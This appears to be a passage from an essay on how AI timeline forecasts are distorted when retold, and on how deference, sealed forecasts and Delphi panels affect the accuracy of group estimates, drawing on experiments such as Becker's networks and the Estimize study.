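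The institute's word "bullish" accurately describes the superforecasters' date of 2028 but overstates what they thought that date meant. Readers who want to use the date as evidence about AI timelines also need the forecasters' reasons, since someone could choose 2028 either because they think AI is becoming wise or because they think the test is easy to pass.

### Experiments on retelling

We know about all these cases because someone checked. Researchers who study retelling instead start with a known message and follow it from person to person.

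In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier gave the first person in each chain of ten information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person told the second, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and they increasingly differed between chains. People passed on their sense of triclosan's risk more faithfully than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's judgment. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases became more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

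A simple invented model shows how much a community's starting views can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance, and each person who passes this on reports a weighted average, with 80% weight on the figure they heard and 20% on their own initial estimate. If everyone in the chain initially believed the chance was 10%, the third person reports about 36% and the tenth about 15%. If everyone initially believed it was 90%, the tenth reports about 87%. Someone at the end of either chain would learn mostly what the people in it already thought.

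In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass messages along chains of eight. Some chains discussed nuclear power, which people dread, and others discussed food additives, which people fear less. The first person in each chain read a balanced text. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, especially when they were about nuclear power. In some chains, the researchers showed the balanced text again to someone further along, but this did not remove the bias.

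Retelling also leaves out facts that have nothing to do with fear. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) followed political information from official reports to news articles and then to messages that people wrote about those articles. She then gave a nationally representative sample either an article or one of the messages. People who read a message learned significantly less, unless its writer was knowledgeable and shared their politics. In that case they learned as many facts as readers of the article, but judged the subject differently. So the bookkeeper may learn about as much about the METR report from a well-informed friend as from a newspaper, though she will probably also pick up some of the friend's attitude to it.

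These experiments start with ordinary people, but much distortion happens earlier. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities on health-related research with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the press release did | News stories that had it, if the press release didn't |
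|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims that went beyond the paper | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release had led to the same number of stories, about seven in ten of the stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims would have followed a press release with the same exaggeration. For exaggerated claims based on animal research, the share would be more than eight in ten. Sumner and colleagues' study was observational, so some journalists might have exaggerated even if the press release had not. The exaggerated releases did not get more coverage, so universities gained no obvious advantage from exaggerating.

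The 23% episode followed the same pattern. Gizmodo's reporter added some errors, but the main one was already in the institute's report. A careful journalist who quoted the report's summary word for word would have repeated it. Catching it required comparing the summary with the survey question about a hundred pages later.

### Whether retelling makes AI seem nearer

Several of these mistakes make AI seem nearer or more dangerous than the original forecasters thought. Dropping the condition on 2050 and reading *AI 2027* as a median both make the date earlier, and "half of AI researchers" comes from the most alarming of several results. The 23% probably overstates the chance of rapid progress too. titotal points out that people who think rapid progress unlikely usually expect its share of the votes to be higher than their own probability for it, because some panelists would choose "rapid"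 in any case. Yet Gizmodo presented the figure as evidence that experts doubted the technology companies, and so as a reason to expect slow progress.

These cases can't show that retelling usually makes timelines sound shorter, because critics found most of them while looking for exaggeration. One of those critics, Bouchard, puts the chance of even the slow scenario by 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Someone equally convinced that AGI is imminent might have searched for retellings that make it seem further off, such as those quoting "2040" as if it were Erdil's whole view.

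The experiments suggest that estimates of extinction risk may well grow more frightening as people pass them on, because the subject is so dreadful. They give no similar reason to expect timelines to shift in one direction, because an early date is bad news to some people and good news to others. Moussaïd and colleagues' results suggest that a date would drift towards whatever the people in the chain already expected, so it might move earlier among Patel's listeners and later in an office full of sceptics.

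Delay has a more predictable effect. Forecasters have mostly been moving their dates earlier, so an old forecast tends to be later than their current one, even when someone repeats it accurately. A year and a half after AI Impacts' 2022 survey, anyone who quoted its date for AI that can do every task, with the definition and spread intact, gave a date 13 years later than researchers did by then. When forecasters move their dates later, as Kokotajlo did in 2025, old forecasts are too early.

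Researchers could measure which way AI forecasts tend to shift as they are passed on by collecting every news story, podcast and post about a set of surveys and comparing each with the original question. Sumner and colleagues did a similar study of health research, but nobody has done this for AI forecasts yet.

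## When deference helps a group and when it harms it

A group can end up worse off if everyone in it adopts the same forecast, even one that reaches them all undistorted. Suppose three people expect AGI in 2028, 2034 and 2046, and it arrives in 2034. Their errors are 6, 0 and 12 years. Squaring these, so that large errors count for more, gives 36, 0 and 144, an average of 60. But the mean of the three estimates is 2036, which is two years out, so the group's squared error is 4.

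If the person who says 2028 is the best-known forecaster and the other two adopt his date, the average squared error falls from 60 to 36. But the group's mean moves to 2028, so its squared error rises from 4 to 36. If all three had adopted 2034, both errors would have fallen to zero, but nobody could have known in advance that 2034 was right.

### Why a group can beat its members

The same arithmetic applies to any set of estimates. Write θ for the true year, xᵢ for each person's estimate and x̄ for the mean of the estimates. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the mean and the distance of the mean from the truth:

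xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term is 2(x̄ − θ) times the average of (xᵢ − x̄), and that average is zero because distances above and below the mean cancel out. This leaves

average of (xᵢ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − θ)²

or, rearranged,

group error = average individual error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance from the group's own mean. In the example, diversity is (64 + 4 + 100) / 3 = 56, and 60 − 56 = 4.

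Diversity can't be negative, so the mean's error is never larger than the average individual error, though it can easily be larger than the best member's. Losing diversity doesn't increase the group's error if the average individual error falls by at least as much. If all three people adopt their mean of 2036, diversity falls to zero, the average individual error falls to 4 and the group's error stays at 4. If they all adopt 2028 instead, diversity falls by 56 but the average individual error falls by only 24, so the group's error rises by 32.

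A little deference to the famous forecaster would have helped, because his estimate was too early and the group's mean was too late. If everyone had moved a quarter of the way towards 2028, the mean would have been exactly 2034. Moving more than halfway would have made the mean less accurate than it was at the start.

### When every member gains and the group loses

In the three-person example, the person who said 2034 lost by deferring. A group can also lose by deferring, even when every member has good reason to do it. Suppose a hundred members of a bookkeepers' association each estimate when software will be able to do their job. Each has an expected squared error of 100, which means being about ten years out, and they don't lean early or late as a group. A well-known forecaster has an expected squared error of 36, and his errors are unrelated to theirs. A member who knows only her own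 estimate and the forecaster's does best by giving his estimate 74% of the weight, which cuts her expected squared error from 100 to about 26.

What this does to the association's average depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. The table gives the expected squared error of three different averages:

| Correlation between members' errors | Members' own estimates | Members' estimates after all have deferred | Own estimates averaged first, then combined with the forecaster's |
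|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 21.0 |

If the members' errors are unrelated, their average is very accurate before they defer. Deferring makes it worse because every estimate then contains the same 74% of the forecaster's mistake, which averaging can't remove. If the correlation between the members' errors is above about 0.2, deferring improves the group's average, because the members already shared a mistake that the forecaster doesn't share.

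Forecasts of AI probably belong nearer the bottom of the table. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that their errors were strongly correlated. An office where everyone expects AI to stay much as it is could therefore improve its average by listening to one good forecaster. But that forecaster's errors must differ from the group's, so a group that already takes its views from Patel gains little from another forecaster who relies on the same evidence.

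In every row, the best result comes from collecting the members' own estimates before anyone defers. Each member can then adopt the combined figure, which will be more accurate than a combination of only her own estimate and the forecaster's.

### Laboratory groups that share their estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned more for more accurate answers. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

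When students saw other people's answers, their own converged and they became more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of the group's answers. To include it, a range around the median had to take in about one more answer on each side than in groups that did not see others' answers.

The identity above shows that if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes this point and cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed it. On average, the students' answers became more accurate after they saw the others' answers. The person misled is an outsider who sees twelve confident answers close together and takes their closeness as a sign of accuracy.

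The Zurich data also show that the choice of average matters. The true number of murders was 198. The mean of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed enormous numbers, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, was 174. Timeline guesses are lopsided in the same way, since they can't be earlier than now but can be centuries away. If three people say 2030, 2035 and 2200, the mean is 2088, which is more than 50 years from any of their guesses.

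### Equal networks and central people

Becker reports a larger experiment that he ran with Devon Brackbill on 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Of these participants, 1,040 were in networks of 40, where they first answered alone and then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In half the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

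The spread of answers fell by more than 40% in both kinds of network, but accuracy depended on who had influence:

| Network | Change in the error of the group's mean | Change in the error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | −10% | −12% |
| One central person, whose first answer pulled the group towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| One central person, whose first answer pulled the group away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

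In the equal networks, individuals' errors also fell by 23%. Among 320 people who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, individuals' errors fell by 3% and the group averages did not improve.

The equal networks improved because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less. This remained true after Becker allowed for accurate people's tendency to start closer to their neighbours. The groups' answers therefore moved towards those of their more accurate members, although nobody had told the groups who those members were.

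Averaged over all the centralized networks, influence made no reliable difference. A central person could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 is further from the truth than the mean but still pulls it in the right direction. The forecaster who said 2028 would have helped in the same way if people had moved only slightly towards him.

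Patel's audience resembles a centralized network, since thousands of people hear him and he hears few of them. Becker chose the central people at random, whereas listeners choose a podcaster partly because they think he is well informed, so Patel may do better than a random person. But any mistake he makes reaches all his listeners at once.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with equal influence when their first estimates roughly followed a bell curve. When a few people gave wildly high answers, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. Those answers pull up an equally weighted average, but a randomly chosen influential member probably didn't give one of them.

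Dates for AGI certainly include wild answers, but a median limits their effect without giving one person control. Wild answers are therefore a weaker reason to rely on someone like Patel than they might seem. Almaatouq and colleagues judged each group by its ordinary average, which wild answers affect more than they affect a median.

Open discussion tends to work like a centralized network, because talkative or stubborn people gain more influence. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that exchanging only numbers should reliably help a group, while discussion helps or harms it depending on its members' initial estimates. For AI timelines, a forum thread is a discussion, while a survey that shows each respondent the median estimate is an exchange of numbers.

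### Hiding other people's forecasts

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, could see which users had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. Over 2,147 earnings announcements, these users' individual forecasts were more accurate. But the more users looked, the less accurate the site's average became, because it left out useful information that only some users had.

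People who look at others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, so Da and Huang persuaded the site to run an experiment in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, it hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the other forecasts. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the truth than the average of the paired forecasts for 62 of 103 announcements. If hiding made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about one time in 40.

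In the pilot, the site also let the same users see the other forecasts and revise their own. The average of their first answers was more accurate than the average of their revised answers for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The gains in accuracy were tiny. For Facebook, the first answers were off by 2.27 cents a share on average and the revised ones by 2.36 cents.

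Estimize was convinced, and in November 2015 it began hiding other people's forecasts from each user until they had made their own. Its average forecast had beaten Wall Street's for 56.7% of companies before the experiments, and it did so for 64.1% in the year after the change. This comparison can't rule out every other cause, but Da and Huang found that the improvement did not come from having more forecasters.

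Da and Huang measured each user's influence on the site by how often others viewed that user, and found that influential users were no more accurate than the rest. Even so, people who saw an influential user's forecast gave less weight to their own information, and the final average moved toward that user's forecast. A listener who assumes a forecaster is good because many people follow him may be making the same mistake.

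Seeing other people's answers made estimates more accurate in Becker's equal networks but made the average forecast on Estimize less accurate. One likely reason is that forecasts on Estimize arrive one after another, so an early mistake can enter many later forecasts. In Becker's networks, everyone answered at the same time and had equal influence. Private information probably matters too. An employee or customer of a company may know something about its sales that other forecasters don't, while people judging a jar of sweets all have the same information.

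On AI timelines, staff at AI companies have private information, while outsiders mostly read the same public reports. An engineer who moves her estimate towards the consensus before telling anyone what she has seen therefore does the group more harm than a bookkeeper who defers. The bookkeeper also has some private information, about how well software handles invoices, but it is much more useful for predicting when firms will automate bookkeeping than for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

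### When beliefs decide what people investigate

Deference can do more damage in research, because what people believe affects which evidence they collect. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers who initially put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but by chance both experiments slightly favor the old one.

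If all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody tests it again and they never find out that they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56% and would have run another experiment. In this example, there is a 16% chance that both experiments give misleading results, in which case sharing the results ends the research.

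Zollman also simulated larger communities in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours, from two neighbours and one central person, or from everyone. Communities in which researchers heard from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment most often, and fully connected communities did so least often. But when fully connected communities succeeded, they got there much faster.

In later simulations, this advantage of knowing less appeared only when the problem was hard. If the new treatment is clearly better, or each experiment includes many patients, limiting communication stops helping and still slows people down. Some philosophers who varied the model's settings concluded that communicating less is poor advice for real research communities.

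Zollman's argument matters little for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because most of the evidence comes in whatever people believe. METR will publish how long a task AI can complete whether people expect superintelligence in 2030 or 2060. The argument matters much more for what AI safety researchers choose to work on. If they all adopted a 2027 date, few would start a new research field or train students, because those projects take years to produce results. Nobody would learn whether the projects would have worked. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years should still value a five-year project at about 80% of what it would otherwise be worth.

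### The modesty debate

People who work on AI risk have argued for years about how much to defer. Gregory Lewis, who distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", argued for epistemic modesty, the view that on most questions a person should believe roughly what the relevant experts believe on balance. On this view, her own opinion is one among many, and she has no reason to think it is more likely to be right because it is hers. The bookkeeper's 10% should therefore have very little effect on her final estimate if many better-informed people have studied the question.

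Critics worry that if everyone in a community defers to others, no one will produce views to defer to. In March 2026 a writer on the EA Forum described falling into this kind of deference. The writer had reasoned that Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter and better informed and had spent thousands more hours on the subject, so a newcomer had almost no chance of being more accurate. But the writer couldn't tell which of them to trust, and half-jokingly considered assigning forecasters to the faces of a die and planning a career around the result.

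The writer came to think that this reasoning for deference was mostly a way to avoid forming a view while feeling humble. Choosing whom to defer to already takes judgment, such as whether to give more weight to superforecasters' track records or company heads' inside information. A person who has copied a date also can't tell how new evidence should change it. And if too many people copy others' forecasts, surveys and prediction markets lose the independent opinions that make them useful.

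Only some of these are objections to modesty. Lewis could accept that surveys need independent opinions and reply that a person can form one, report it and then defer in their own decisions. His two credences are meant for this. In practice, though, people forget where their beliefs came from, and an estimate someone adopted from Cotra two years ago can start to feel like their own.

A newcomer can also improve the group's forecast without being more accurate than Kokotajlo. Suppose a leading forecaster's expected squared error is 36 and a newcomer's is 144, so she typically misses by twice as many years as he does. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives her estimate a fifth of the weight and has an expected squared error of 28.8, which is 20% lower than his alone. Her estimate adds nothing if she copied it from him.

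Another proposal is that how much people defer should depend on their job. Someone deciding how to spend a foundation's money needs accurate beliefs and should defer freely. A researcher looking for new ideas should avoid thinking like everyone else, because ten people find more when they search in different places. A forecaster whom others rely on should take care to report his own view. The proposal fits the arithmetic above, but many people in AI safety do more than one of these jobs.

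A researcher can also explore an unpopular idea without believing it. She might think AGI is likely by 2030 and still work on something that would matter only if AGI took until 2040, because few others are doing so. Separating plans from beliefs is also useful inside organisations. A manager can ask staff to plan for AGI in 2029 so that their projects fit together, and staff can follow the plan even if they expect AGI in 2040. Problems arise when nobody says that 2029 is a planning assumption and new employees adopt it as their own forecast.

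### Saying whom one follows

Much of this would be easier to manage if people said where their dates came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives examples of how to do this. One person might say that she put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, and another that she has no view of her own and doesn't know whom to trust. The post also recommends asking others how they reached their dates. It warns that when nobody asks, groups of friends converge on a date for no good reason and people never have to check whether their way of deferring makes sense.

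One reader replied that asking often doesn't work. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader then asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who had counted the dozen people as independent sources would still have been far too confident.

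Nobody has tested whether naming sources improves people's timelines. The closest evidence is Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, in which most people counted overlapping reports twice until the researchers drew their attention to the separate estimates the reports were based on. This suggests that listeners could make good use of sources if speakers named them.

### Publishing one's own number

Forecasters can also publish the views they held before taking other people's into account. One participant in a 2026 forum discussion of timelines gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The participant said these figures were deliberately close to their own view, to avoid starting a chain of deference. Taking other people's views into account would have widened the distribution and moved the median later.

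The figures are between an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, so a listener can't tell exactly how much of other people's opinion they already include. Giving a number for each, as the bookkeeper could do with her colleague, would solve this. The participant admitted the two are hard to separate, because the personal view came from talking to many people.

Forecasters may still hesitate to publish a number that could hurt their track record, but surveys can remove that risk by collecting both numbers anonymously. No experiment has compared timelines reported this way with ordinary ones.

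### Sealed first forecasts

The remedy with the best evidence is to hide other people's answers until everyone has given their own. Da and Huang tested it in an experiment, and Estimize then adopted it. But they tested it on forecasts of company earnings, where forecasters learn the answer within weeks, and the gain was small. Users also still saw Wall Street's average forecast, so their forecasts were not free of outside influence.

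The same limit would matter more for AI timelines. If someone asked Patel's listeners for sealed forecasts today, their answers would already reflect years of listening to him. The best time to collect forecasts is just after new evidence appears and before the commentary starts. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, Patel and Mowshowitz all responded to METR's report within about two weeks. If each had recorded a forecast after reading the report and before reading the others' responses, readers could now see how far the report alone had moved each forecast.

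Results from Becker's equal networks suggest that exchanging estimates after sealing them can help, as long as nobody dominates. A group can keep both the sealed and the revised answers, using the sealed ones to measure how much its members really agree and letting each member act on the revised ones.

### Panels that publish their reasons

The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-20th century, applies some of these remedies to a panel of experts. They answer anonymously and give their reasons, read everyone else's responses, and then revise their own. Anonymity keeps famous members from swaying the others by reputation, and sharing reasons lets people change their minds because of an argument rather than a number.

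Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it with 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, from false information to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, but did not forecast when AGI would arrive. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, the number fell to five.

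A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is very different from a 10% chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study shows that a large panel can exchange reasons about AI anonymously, but it can't yet show whether doing so made the answers more accurate, because the five-year period runs to late 2030.

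Other panels summarize the evidence and the disagreement among experts instead of producing one number. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts from many countries writes for governments, does this for AI's capabilities and risks. Readers can see that some experts expect very rapid progress and others don't, which an average would hide, and can look at the reasons on each side. But someone like the bookkeeper, who has to decide whether to pay for a retraining course, still has to turn that disagreement into a probability. Nobody has tested whether people who read such a report do this better than people who are given only a median.
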